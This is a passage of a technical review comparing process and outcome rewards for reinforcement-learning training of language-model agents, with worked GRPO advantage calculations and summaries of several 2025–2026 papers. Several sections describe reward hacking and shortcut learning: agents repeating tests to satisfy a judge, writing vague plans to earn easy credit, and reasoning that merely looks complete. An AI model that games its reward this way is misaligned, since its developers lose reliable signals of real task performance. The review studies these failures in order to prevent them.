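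These results show the value of a good plan, but the reward does not measure whether the agent follows the plan. The method relies on the second model to execute every step. It also needs a reference plan for every training question, and it gives less reward to a valid plan that uses different tools or uses the same tools in a different order.

### Checking one turn at a time

Some search agents do not write a full plan. They decide on one search, read the results and then decide what to do next. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, measure whether each part of this process follows from the one before. They call all three of their measures faithfulness, but each compares a different pair of texts:

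- **Thought and search:** does the search address a gap in knowledge that the preceding thought raised?
- **Results and thought:** does the next thought make proper use of what the search returned?
- **Thought and answer:** does the last thought support the final answer?

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judges the first two. For the first and third, a smaller model also checks whether one text logically implies the other.

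Xu and colleagues applied these measures to agents trained on outcome rewards. For the 7-billion-parameter agent Search-R1, on questions that need several searches, 81.7% of searches followed from the preceding thought, but only 56.4% of thoughts made proper use of the results. An agent that ignores its results has carried out the planned search in form only. This problem can be missed if only accuracy is measured. On simpler questions, two versions of Search-R1 answered 48.0% and 48.8% correctly, but made proper use of the results in 68.5% and 24.1% of cases, respectively.

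The measure for answers is less certain. On the simpler questions, the test for logical implication accepted 58.3% of the first version's answers, while a test that only checked whether the last thought contained the answer's wording accepted 80.8%.

Xu and colleagues' training method, VERITAS, adds such measures to the reward. Compared with Search-R1, it improved the use of results by around 14% and the support for answers by around 7.7%. We would expect some improvement because the training rewarded these measures. But the agent also became more accurate, so it had not simply learned to get higher scores from the judge.

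The measures compare neighbouring texts, so they can miss a skipped step. Suppose the agent writes in a thought that it needs the birth years of two film directors, but then searches for only one. The search follows from the thought, and the next thought may summarise the results correctly. The omission lowers the reward only if a later thought does not use the search results before it or does not support the answer.

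### Penalties for empty actions

A reward for completing steps can encourage an agent to act out the steps without making progress. Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Lean4AgenticRL* with agents that repair software and use a command line. The agent explores the task, writes a plan with several stages and carries it out. Another language model turns the plan into conditions that each stage must meet, written in the proof language Lean. A stage scores +1 if the agent has met its conditions by the end, and −1 otherwise. A language model judges some of the conditions, and an agent may be able to satisfy that model by running the same test repeatedly.

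Wang and colleagues therefore added six rules against empty actions. An agent breaks a rule if it:

- runs the same command three times in a row;
- runs a command that does nothing, such as a pause;
- uses a command only to print fixed text;
- writes a script that only prints fixed text;
- takes no action in any step before the last;
- repeats a command within a stage without having changed anything.

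Breaking a rule lowers the reward for that step to −1, unless it is already lower. Following the rules earns nothing, so an agent cannot use them to raise its reward by adding actions. In a successful attempt, an ordinary step earns 1.5 in a completed stage and 0.5 in a failed one. The stage scores and penalties apply only to tasks on which every attempt failed or at least 75% succeeded. On other tasks, each step gets only the outcome reward.

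In a short training run, a 9-billion-parameter model trained with the penalties solved 56.0% of issues in a standard test of software repair, compared with 49.4% when trained without them. The model trained without penalties repeated commands 66.8% more often than the untrained model. It also used 18.7% more tool calls than the model trained with penalties, which almost never repeated commands.

Penalties of this kind cannot detect missing steps, and an agent that does less has fewer chances to break a rule. The stage scores do not fully solve this problem, because the training algorithm applies them to the steps within each stage. If the agent never starts a promised stage, there are no steps to receive the −1. In ParaAgent, the coverage score falls for every scheduled tool that the agent leaves out.

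### Abandoned plans and vague plans

A good reward should not penalise an agent that plans to reproduce a bug before repairing it, finds that it cannot write a correct test, and rightly goes straight to the repair. It should also not favour an agent with a vague plan over one with a specific plan. An agent may plan only to "look into the issue and fix it" because almost anything it does will fulfil that plan.

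| Design | Rightly abandons a bad plan | Writes a vague or very short plan |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance scores | Loses marks | Can get full marks |
| Plan Before Search | No penalty if the answer is at least partly right | Can get the full plan reward when the answer is wrong |
| ParaAgent | May write a new plan after a failure or new information | Loses reward for missing necessary tools |
| PEARL | Cannot change the plan | Loses reward for missing steps |
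| VERITAS | May change direction at each turn | Depends on how strict the check is |
| Lean4AgenticRL | May return to earlier stages, but an unfinished stage costs reward | Gains no direct reward for an easy plan |

The experiments by Liu and colleagues include examples of bad plans. Each model consistently failed to solve between 4 and 16 issues with a plan but consistently solved them without one. In the cases they inspected, the plan led the model to write a wrong test, and the model then repeatedly failed to find a repair that passed it. Without the plan, the model skipped the test and wrote a correct repair, though it may have remembered the repair from its training data. An agent that skips reproduction but otherwise follows the plan gets an overall compliance score of 0.83, so the score would penalise the better decision in these cases.

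ParaAgent deals most directly with cases where the plan may need to change. A separate reward gives credit for a new plan when a tool fails or returns new information, and none for repeating a plan when nothing has changed. The agent can therefore abandon a plan, but it has to replace it with a new one that the program can check. The old plan's score still counts towards a weighted average, so changing plans may lower that average. In PEARL, by contrast, the second model carries out the whole plan even if an early result shows that it was wrong.

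Vague plans are harder to prevent. If agents could choose their own phases, one could plan only to patch the code, do only that, and score 1 on all of Liu and colleagues' measures. A more careful agent with the same plan might also find the relevant code and test its repair, but its phase fidelity would then be only 1/3.

Word overlap has a similar weakness. If the plan in Qian and colleagues' method is "find the relevant information" and the thought is "first, I need to find the relevant information", F1 is 0.67 and the plan reward is 1. This can do harm even at a weight of 0.1, because when every answer to a question is wrong, only the plan and format rewards distinguish the rollouts, and GRPO magnifies small differences in reward. In VERITAS, a lenient judge could accept a thought such as "I need more information" as justification for almost any search. The same thought would fail a strict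 test of logical implication, because it does not imply any particular search.

ParaAgent and PEARL discourage vague plans by requiring the model to name specific tools and comparing its choices with a reference. Suppose a task in ParaAgent needs four tools, but the agent schedules only two and runs both. L₄ is still 1, but another reward, equal to 0.4 times the share of the reference tools that the agent ran, falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The agent may lose more if its answer is incomplete. For this comparison, someone again has to supply a list of what the task requires.

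Lean4AgenticRL avoids the need for such a list by giving the text of the plan only the outcome reward, so that text earns no extra credit when the plan is easy to complete. Plans may still become shorter during training. On one chess task, the 27-billion-parameter model completed 2 of 8 planned stages before training, then 4 of 7, 5 of 6 and finally 5 of 5. Completing five stages of an eight-stage plan would have given 63% coverage instead of 100%, so the shorter plan accounts for part of the improvement. The shorter plan was good enough in this case, because the last attempt was the only one of the four that solved the task.

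## Combining outcome, step and consistency scores

GRPO computes each rollout's advantage from a single number, so a developer who wants to reward correct answers, complete reasoning and consistency has to combine three scores into one. The combining rule determines which faults training discourages, and under several common rules a rollout that skips steps still gets a positive advantage.

| Rollout | Outcome (o) | Coverage (v) | Consistency (k) | Process score (p) |
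|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: skips two steps | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| C: makes a slip | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D: contradicts its own working | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

Coverage here counts every required calculation the rollout attempts, right or wrong. C and D therefore have a coverage of 1, instead of the 1/3 they got when only correct calculations counted, and B, C and D each lose marks on only one score. The process score p is the average of coverage and consistency.

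### Five rules applied to the same group

- **Weighted sum:** r = o + p, which gives coverage and consistency a weight of 0.5 each.
- **Product:** r = o · v · k.
- **Process reward for right answers only:** r = o + o · p.
- **Process reward for wrong answers only:** r = o + (1 − o) · 0.5p.
- **Override with deductions:** a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.5p. The program then subtracts 0.3 for skipping steps and 0.3 for a contradiction.

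These rules give the following advantages:

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Process scores have no effect if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.58 | always |
| Weighted sum | +1.27 | +0.35 | −1.50 | −0.12 | they are equal |
| Product | +1.63 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.82 | every answer is wrong |
| Right answers only | +0.92 | +0.49 | −1.68 | +0.27 | every answer is wrong |
| Wrong answers only | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.58 | every answer is right |
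| Override with deductions | +1.54 | −0.14 | −1.26 | −0.14 | they and the deductions are equal |

In the weighted sum, a high score can make up for a low one. B loses a third of a point for skipping two steps but earns a full point for the right answer, so training still reinforces it. If every answer in a group is wrong, the sum favours the most complete and consistent of the wrong solutions. This can help a model learn a hard problem, but it also rewards text that only looks complete.

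Multiplying the scores removes this trade. B's advantage is zero, but only because its reward of 1/3 happens to equal the group average. If A were another copy of C, B would have the only reward above zero and an advantage of +1.73. The product also gives C's honest mistake the same advantage as D's contradiction, −0.82.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, mathematically compared adding a second score to the task reward with multiplying the two. In a sum, the second score affects the advantage even when the task reward is the same for every rollout. In a product, the task reward scales the effect of the second score, so improving that score doesn't increase the reward for a failed attempt. Their second score rewarded short responses. When they added it to the task reward, responses quickly became shorter and performance fell at every weight they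 tried. Multiplying the two avoided this.

Giving the process reward only for right answers, as ParaAgent does with its plan score, protects against the same shortcut. But in this group it penalises skipping less than the sum does, because C now gets no reward, which lowers the average and raises B's advantage from +0.35 to +0.49. The rule is more useful when every answer is right, because then only the process score differs between rollouts.

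*Plan Before Search* gives the process reward only to wrong answers, which makes no difference in this example. Three rollouts have a reward of 1 and the fourth has less, and normalisation produces the same advantages however much less it has. The rule can help only when several rollouts fail in different ways.

Of these rules, only the deductions discourage both B and D without treating C like either of them. But this depends on how much C earns. If C earned nothing for its wrong answer, the same deductions would leave B and D at +0.27.

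### How large the penalty for skipping must be

If consistency keeps its weight of 0.5 in the sum and coverage has a weight of w, B's reward minus the group average is 0.375 − w/2. B's advantage is therefore negative only when w exceeds 0.75.

| Coverage weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.27 | +0.35 | −1.50 | −0.12 |
| 0.75 | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 | 0 |
| 1 | +1.50 | −0.35 | −1.27 | +0.12 |
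| 1.5 | +1.51 | −0.90 | −0.90 | +0.30 |
| 4 | +1.04 | −1.62 | +0.04 | +0.54 |

D's advantage turns positive at the same weight, because penalising B more heavily lowers the average that GRPO compares D with. No coverage weight in this table gives both B and D a negative advantage, so the consistency weight has to rise too. With weights of 1.2 for coverage and 1 for consistency, the advantages are −0.24 for B and −0.73 for D. C's complete but wrong solution scores higher than B's incomplete but correct one when the coverage weight is above 1.5, and training reinforces C when it is above 3.75.

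The threshold also varies by group. Any positive coverage weight makes B's advantage negative in a group of B and three copies of A, but the weight has to exceed 1.5 to do so in a group of B and three copies of C. A fixed weight therefore discourages skipping most reliably on easy problems and may still reinforce it on hard ones, where right answers are rare.

Weights are also hard to tune when one score is much easier to earn than another. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. The model first learned to keep its responses short, which lowered its accuracy. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how many responses went over the limit. Giving the length reward only for correct answers had a much larger effect. Under ordinary GRPO,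 the share of overlong responses on AIME problems rose from 2.1% to 29.2%, and accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%. A consistency score, which is also easy to earn, may need a similar condition.

### SAIL-RL: multiplying the scores

Shu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL-RL*, trained models to answer questions about images with a reward based on a product:

R = 0.9 · (judgement · thinking · answer) + 0.1 · format

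The judgement score is 1 if the model correctly decides whether the question needs reasoning, and 0 otherwise. A model that guesses on a hard question without reasoning therefore earns at most 0.1, even if its answer is right. The thinking score is the average of three scores of 0 or 1 from another language model, which checks whether the reasoning is logical, gets its facts right, and justifies the answer.

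Shu and colleagues compare the product to a logical AND gate, in which one failure removes the whole reward. But because the thinking score is an average, failing one of its three checks lowers that score by only a third. In the pen problem, B would probably fail the third check, for unsupported leaps, and D would fail both that check and the one for logic. If all four rollouts earn the judgement and format scores, the rewards are 1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.4. B's advantage is then +0.45, so this reward would still reinforce its skipped steps.

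For an 8-billion-parameter model, the team compared the product with the plain average of the three scores:

| Reward | MathVision | LogicVista |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Average of the three scores | 46.1 | 60.7 |
| Product of the three scores | 49.4 | 63.8 |

Both benchmarks test reasoning about images. The average did slightly worse than rewarding the answer alone, which suggests that adding process scores carelessly can hurt performance. However, the average gave the answer only a third of the weight. A sum with more weight on the answer might have done better, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of multiplying.

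The form of the thinking score mattered about as much as the rule for combining it. When the judge gave scores anywhere between 0 and 1 instead of either 0 or 1, results fell by 2.1 points on MathVision and 4.4 on LogicVista. Shu and colleagues attribute this to noise, since a judge cannot reliably tell a solution worth 0.7 from one worth 0.8. Adjusting the relative weights of the three checks changed results by less than a point.

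### ReCode: a process reward only for working code

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs. It earns a process reward only if its program passes every test:

R = format + outcome + process, if the program passes every test

R = format, otherwise

The process score, between 0 and 1, comes from a reward model. To train it, Fan and colleagues had a language model write reasoning for programming problems, then produce improved versions and damaged ones with flaws such as factual errors or logical gaps. The reward model learned to score the better version higher. It is still fairly weak, scoring the better reasoning higher in 62.6% of 219 human-checked pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

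The condition matters more with a weak judge. When the team added the process score to the other rewards, the score rose to nearly 1 within 50 training steps, but the programs stopped improving. Multiplying the process score by the share of tests passed worked better than adding it, but worse than the strict condition. Under the strict condition, the process score rose gradually and the programs continued to improve.

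On average across several programming benchmarks, the model solved 50.4% of problems before training, 54.9% after GRPO with only the outcome and format rewards, and 58.5% with ReCode. The same reward model also raised the average over three mathematics benchmarks from 48.0% to 51.5%. One of those benchmarks has only 30 problems, so its rise from 26.7% to 33.3% means two more problems solved.

These results do not show whether the model skipped fewer steps. The process score penalises both gaps in the logic and redundant steps, and the model trained with it wrote 23.4% fewer tokens than the one trained without it. ReCode's condition also has the weakness of the "right answers only" rule, because a program that passes its tests after incomplete reasoning can still get a positive advantage when others in its group fail.

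### An override for the right answer

Clay and colleagues also tested a process reward on a single AIME problem, which asks for the number of integer pairs (x, y) between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factorises, giving two linear equations with 67 and 51 solutions. Both include the pair (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117.

A 32-billion-parameter judge checked each rollout for five milestones:

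| Milestone | Reward |
|---|---|
| Sets up a correct method, such as factorising | 0.05 |
| Finds the relationships between x and y | 0.05 |
| Applies the limits of −100 and 100 correctly | 0.10 |
| Counts the solutions of at least one equation | 0.15 |
| Subtracts the pair counted twice | 0.25 |

Later milestones are worth more so that a model has a reason to continue. With equal rewards, it might learn to complete three milestones and stop. The final answer can override this total:

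base = 1, if the answer is 117

base = 0.6, if the answer is 118

base = the sum of the milestone rewards, otherwise

A model that forgets to subtract the repeated pair gets 118, which is a near miss. The program then subtracts 0.3 if the model repeats earlier steps in a loop without reaching the right answer, and 0.5 if it does not put its final answer in a box. Negative totals become 0.

The loop penalty stops a model from collecting partial credit by repeating easy steps, but the floor at 0 limits its effect. A rollout that reaches only the first three milestones scores 0.20 before the penalty and 0 after it, the same as a rollout that reaches none. With four milestones, it would score 0.05 after the penalty.

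Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts before training. Training on the outcome alone raised this to 10.2%, and training with the milestones raised it to 92.2%. This is strong evidence that partial credit can help a model find a solution it rarely produces. But the researchers wrote the milestones for this one problem and tested the model on the same problem, so the result gives little evidence about whether the model learned to reason more completely in general.

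Another version of the model, which the team had first trained to avoid the correct solution, never gave the right answer even with the milestones. Its average reward still rose to about 0.6, the most a wrong answer can earn, so partial credit could hardly raise it further.

The milestones do not penalise skipping when the answer is right. A model that writes 117 in a box with no working earns 1, while one that completes all five milestones but then makes a mistake earns 0.6. This suits the experiment, whose purpose was to help a model reach the answer. To discourage skipping as well, the deductions would have to apply after the override, so that they also lower the reward for right answers.

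### How normalisation changes a penalty

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the weight that a developer chooses is not the weight that training applies. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give the exact relationship:

effective weight = chosen weight × (standard deviation of the score / standard deviation of the total reward)

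In the weighted sum for the pens, coverage and consistency both have a chosen weight of 0.5, but their effective weights are 0.40 and 0.60. Coverage has the lower effective weight because it varies less in this group, as B still carries out one of its three steps. The outcome's effective weight is 1.20.

Normalisation magnifies small differences, so B gets −1.73 in a group with three copies of A whether the weight on coverage is 0.5 or 0.01. This helps correct a model that skips steps on problems it always gets right, but it magnifies a judge's mistakes just as much. If the judge wrongly marks one step as missing in one of four identical solutions, that solution also gets −1.73.

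A large penalty for something else has the opposite effect. *SLIC* (2026), which trains models to improve analogue circuits, penalises invalid actions by a fixed amount and notes that these failures can dominate the variation in a group and compress the differences among the valid actions. If C's reward in the weighted sum were −5 because its answer was in the wrong format, A would get +0.67 and B +0.56. The gap would shrink from 0.92 to 0.11, even though the penalty for skipping was the same.

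Raising the penalty for skipping only helps up to a point. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves that no advantage in a group of G rollouts can exceed √(G − 1) in magnitude, which is 1.73 for four rollouts and 3.87 for sixteen. As the deduction from one rollout grows, its advantage approaches this limit and the differences among the other rollouts' advantages shrink towards zero. A huge deduction from B would push the advantages of A, C and D towards +0.58, even though C's answer is wrong.

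*REI* (2026) proposes making a penalty proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so that its effect stays roughly the same whether the other rewards are close together or far apart. However, if the standard deviation is calculated from the outcome reward, a penalty for skipped steps falls to zero when every answer in the group is right, which is when it is most useful.

### Normalising each score separately

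Another solution, which Liu and colleagues propose in *GDPO*, is to calculate a separate advantage for each score and add them. They point out that in a group of two, GRPO gives the same advantages to total rewards of 0 and 1 as to totals of 0 and 2, so a response that satisfies both rewards gets no larger an advantage than one that satisfies only one. Normalising each reward separately makes the second pair's advantages twice as large as the first's.

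For a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning to use software tools, this raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and the share of correctly formatted responses from 76.3% to 80.7%, averaged over five runs. Simply leaving out the division by the standard deviation instead gave an accuracy of 29.3%, and none of the responses had the right format.

In the pen problem, normalising each score separately and weighting them equally gives A an advantage of +1.73 and the other three −0.58 each. Those three get the same advantage because each fails on one score that the rest of the group passes, and normalisation ignores how serious the failure is. Halving the weights on coverage and consistency changes the advantages of B and D to 0 and that of C to −1.15.

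*PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) normalises the process score only among rollouts with the right answer. A wrong answer gets its ordinary outcome advantage and no process advantage. Applying this rule to coverage and consistency separately gives A +1.99, B −0.13, C −1.73 and D −0.13. Training then discourages both skipping and contradiction, and a right answer still counts for more than a wrong one.

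Tan and colleagues used a single process score of 0, 0.5 or 1, which a language model assigned after reading a reference solution. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each rule and tested it on OlympiadBench:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | 46.3% |
| Outcome × process | 46.7% |
| Separate normalisation over the whole group | 49.6% |
| Separate normalisation among right answers | 51.3% |

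The product of the outcome and process scores barely improved on the outcome reward, though it gained more in SAIL-RL. Tan and colleagues suggest that the product gives almost no signal when every answer is right and the process scores are similar. This cannot explain the whole advantage of their own method, because in such a group the product equals the process score and GRPO normalises it exactly as their method does. The advantage must come from groups with both right and wrong answers, where the outcome causes most of the variation in the product and the process score has little effect.

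The method also made more of the rollouts useful for training. Late in training, 69% of rollouts had zero advantage when only the outcome reward was used, compared with about 44% under the new method. Training with random scores in place of the judge's did worse than GRPO, so the benefit did not come merely from having more rollouts with a nonzero advantage.

### When every rollout skips the same step

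None of these rules can correct an omission that every rollout in a group shares. If all four rollouts about pens leave out the subtraction, they all receive the same penalty, and subtracting the average reward cancels it. If the scores are multiplied together, the lower coverage score scales every reward by the same factor, and dividing by the standard deviation removes that factor.

Normalisation can also remove the effect of a bonus. *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency* (2026) analyses a consistency bonus that is equal for every correct rollout in a group. This bonus only increases the reward for being correct, so it has no effect after normalisation unless the total includes other rewards.

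Adjusting the penalty's weight automatically does not solve the problem either. The method of Girgis and colleagues lets a developer set a maximum rate for an unwanted behaviour, and raises the penalty's weight while the model exceeds that rate. If the limit were 5% and every rollout skipped the subtraction, the weight would keep rising, but it would have no effect because the normalised penalty would be zero in every group.

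Training can reinforce the step only if at least one rollout includes it. If the model includes it in 1% of its attempts, a group of 16 has about a 15% chance of containing at least one. When only one rollout includes the step and the rollouts are otherwise equal, normalisation helps by giving that rollout an advantage of +3.87 and the others −0.26 each. If the model never includes the step, a developer has to introduce it another way, such as with the worked examples that Yu and colleagues used before reinforcement learning.

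## How training on process and on outcome differ in effect

Outcome reward can improve a model's reasoning without scoring it. Sound reasoning usually reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, so rewarding right answers should make sound reasoning more common. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) formalises this idea as a theorem about GRPO. The theorem is the best theoretical argument for doing without process rewards.

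### Why rewarding answers can improve reasoning

The theorem divides the rollouts on a question into those with correct reasoning and those with incorrect reasoning. In an earlier version of the paper, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) define correct reasoning as both accurate and complete. By that definition rollout B in the pen problem, which jumps from 12 × 8 = 96 to the answer, has incorrect reasoning. The theorem uses three numbers:

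- p is the share of rollouts with correct reasoning.
- α is the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer.
- β is the chance that incorrect reasoning leads to the right answer anyway.

Wen and colleagues assume that α is greater than β, that the group is large, and that it contains both right and wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward μ and its standard deviation σ are:

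μ = pα + (1 − p)β

σ = √(μ(1 − μ))

A rollout with correct reasoning earns α on average, so its average advantage is (α − μ) / σ. For incorrect reasoning it is (β − μ) / σ. Substituting the formula for μ gives:

correct reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

incorrect reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

The first is positive and the second negative whenever α exceeds β. On average, each update then makes correct reasoning more likely. The size of the effect depends on the gap between α and β, as these examples with p = 0.3 show:

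| α | β | Average advantage, correct reasoning | Average advantage, incorrect reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1.53 | −0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | +0.70 | −0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | −0.14 | +0.06 |

In the last row, incorrect reasoning succeeds more often than correct reasoning, so the assumption fails and training makes the reasoning worse.

These are averages, and GRPO still gives every right answer in a group the same advantage, however the model reached it. In the third row, each right answer gets +0.40 and each wrong answer gets −2.53. Incorrect reasoning has a negative average advantage only because it fails 15% of the time, compared with 10% for correct reasoning. Outcome reward therefore discourages a shortcut only through the attempts where it fails.

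### How shortcuts weaken the premise

β is itself an average over every kind of incorrect reasoning, so a low value can hide a shortcut that always works. Take the second row of the table, and suppose that 20% of all rollouts copy the last number in the question, which happens to be the answer. The other 50% with incorrect reasoning are right 16% of the time. β is still 0.4 and correct reasoning still gets +0.70, but the shortcut gets +0.90.

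Training then reinforces the shortcut more strongly than the correct reasoning. As other kinds of incorrect reasoning become rarer, the shortcut makes up a larger share of the incorrect reasoning that remains, and β rises towards 1. If α stays at 0.9, β eventually exceeds it and the premise fails. Wen and colleagues instead expect the gap to widen during training, because α rises as reasoning improves and β falls as spurious associations weaken. That seems plausible for questions without a reliable shortcut.

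They also accept that the premise can fail from the start, because a model may have learned biases or false beliefs that happen to produce right answers. They suspect this is why DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed languages and wrote reasoning that was hard to read.

The format of the question also affects β. Random guessing gives a β of 0.25 on a question with four options and 0.5 on a yes-or-no question, but a program that has to pass a set of tests is very hard to guess. If a model can answer without reasoning, what it writes hardly affects its success, so α and β are almost equal. This may have happened on many of the puzzles in the 40-task study by Yu and colleagues, where answer-only training often left reasoning that contributed little to the answer.

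### What answer-only training did to a larger model

Wen and colleagues tested their argument by comparing DAPO-Qwen-32B with Qwen2.5-32B, the base model from which another team had trained it using outcome reward on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They used an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to check each chain of thought several times, and inspected some of the decisive cases by hand.

When only the answer had to be correct, the base model caught up with the model trained by reinforcement learning after enough attempts. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Its lead was especially large on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data was collected, so neither model could have memorised the answers from that data. The trained model's lead was less clear on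 two easier sets of problems, and it had no lead on Minerva, which includes many physics questions with free-form answers.

The team then repeated the training to see when the reasoning improved. The share of right answers with correct reasoning rose from early in training, although the reward did not measure reasoning. After 400 steps, the model almost always gave the right answer to most of the training questions it had mastered. Yet on the median question, the judge accepted the reasoning behind only about 70% of those right answers. Outcome reward could not correct the reasoning in the other 30%, because all the advantages are zero once every answer in a group is right.

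A further experiment relied less on the judge. Wen and colleagues trained fresh copies of Qwen2.5-32B to imitate solutions from different stages of training. Copies trained on solutions from later stages were more accurate, even when the judge had found errors in those solutions. Copies trained on the final model's solutions matched that model's accuracy on single attempts.

This is good evidence that outcome reward can improve reasoning in a model much larger than most models in studies of process rewards. But Wen and colleagues compared the trained model with an untrained one, not with one trained on process reward. Mang and colleagues did compare the two kinds of reward, on a 4-billion-parameter model, and their rubric reward produced far more solutions with sound reasoning than outcome reward did.

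### A theory in which shortcuts win

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion from different assumptions. They distinguish the logic needed to derive an answer from a shortcut, such as a familiar phrase, that predicts the answer only on the training questions. They assume the shortcut is much easier to learn and predicts the reward so well that the logic adds nothing to the prediction. Outcome training then favours a model that represents the shortcut and retains little further information about the logic.

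The two theorems are compatible. Chen and colleagues' first assumption roughly means that α and β in Wen and colleagues' formulas are equal on the training questions, and when they are equal, those formulas also give correct reasoning no advantage. The preference for the shortcut comes from the second assumption, which Chen and colleagues argue for but do not derive from how GRPO works.

They also show why more data of the same kind may not help. Let η be the share of problem types on which the shortcut still works, and δ the smallest average loss on the rest. The average loss on new problems is at least (1 − η)δ, however many training examples there are. If the shortcut works on 80% of problem types and always fails on the others, a model that relies on it gets at least 20% wrong.

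According to a third theorem, process rewards exclude the shortcut if a model that uses it cannot write steps that pass verification. The result depends largely on this condition, and a model that recalls an answer may still be able to write a convincing derivation, as in the trigonometry case that Barez and colleagues describe. Chen and colleagues reply that the verifier does not have to be perfect as long as its weaknesses differ from those of the model.

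Their experiment changed the rules of arithmetic. Under the usual rules, 2 + 3 × 4 is 14, but if addition comes before multiplication, it is 20. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote problems from the MATH benchmark in this way, leaving 472 that had a solution. Each problem stated its new rule, and a model that used the familiar rule instead would get the wrong answer.

| Model | Training | Usual rules | Changed rules |
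|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Outcome | 68.0% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Process | 69.9% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Outcome | 79.2% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Process | 81.1% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Outcome | 46.4% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Process | 47.8% | 36.8% |

The models trained on outcomes often restated the new rule and then calculated with the old one. On ordinary problems the two kinds of training gave similar results, so a standard benchmark would not have shown most of the difference.

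The cause is less certain. Chen and colleagues do not say how they built the step verifier or whether the process-trained models' training included changed rules. If it did, that practice could explain much of the gain. The comparison also leaves out the untrained models, which may already have had trouble with changed rules, so it cannot show that outcome reward created the weakness.

### Supported steps and right answers

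Two studies of models that read documents measured both the answers and the reasoning. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GRPO, using a reward either for the answer alone or for the answer plus the share of steps that a process reward model judged faithful. A step counts as faithful if its claims are supported by the supplied text or follow logically from it. Some questions required deduction from a short passage, and others required facts from several documents.

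| Model | Training | Score, deduction | Score, documents | Faithful steps, Qwen judge | Faithful steps, Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | None | 50.7 | 17.7 | 67.7 | 68.2 |
| 1.7B | Answer | 53.5 | 39.1 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| 1.7B | Answer and steps | 56.0 | 40.1 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| 4B | None | 69.5 | 49.1 | 77.3 | 74.3 |
| 4B | Answer | 70.2 | 53.8 | 77.7 | 75.6 |
| 4B | Answer and steps | 72.3 | 55.2 | 78.7 | 76.2 |
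| 8B | None | 69.7 | 53.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| 8B | Answer | 73.5 | 60.2 | 76.1 | 77.5 |
| 8B | Answer and steps | 73.9 | 63.5 | 79.1 | 79.8 |

On the smallest model, the answer reward more than doubled the score on document questions but made the steps less faithful. Faithfulness fell less at 8 billion parameters and did not fall at 4 billion. Adding the step reward gave the best result in every column at every size, though some of the margins are small and the paper doesn't report how much results varied between runs.

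The gains in faithfulness are probably somewhat overstated. The process reward model was trained on labels that Qwen and Gemma models had agreed on, and the judges in the last two columns come from the same two families, so they may share its mistakes. The answer scores avoid this problem because they measure word overlap with the correct answer. They also rose, so the models had not just learned to write text that the judges score highly.

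The step reward took time to affect answers. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the step-reward and answer-only curves were nearly the same for about 400 training steps. The answer-only curve then levelled off at 0.62 to 0.64, while the step-reward curve reached 0.65 to 0.66. Because the step reward is a share of the written steps, it does not fall when a model leaves out a necessary step.

*FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) rewarded models for following the stages of evidence-based medicine, which penalises some omissions. The models answer medical questions and can search for evidence first. A judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, applies a rubric with 15 criteria for asking a clear question, finding evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and reviewing the decision. A model that has search results but does not assess them fails the criteria for appraisal.

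The paper compares two ways of using these scores. An episode-level reward gives one process score to the whole rollout. A step-level reward scores each step only on the criteria relevant to it, then compares the step with those that other rollouts took in a similar situation. The table shows average accuracy on seven medical benchmarks.

| Reward | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6% | 52.5% |
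| Outcome | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Outcome and episode-level process | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| Outcome and step-level process | 47.8% | 61.2% |

The episode-level reward added almost nothing to the outcome reward. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how credit was assigned to steps. If a model makes a good first search but later misreads the results, an episode-level score lowers the advantage of the search because of the later error. Comparing similar steps did not help much while the score still covered the whole episode. Most of the improvement came when the researchers also scored each step separately.

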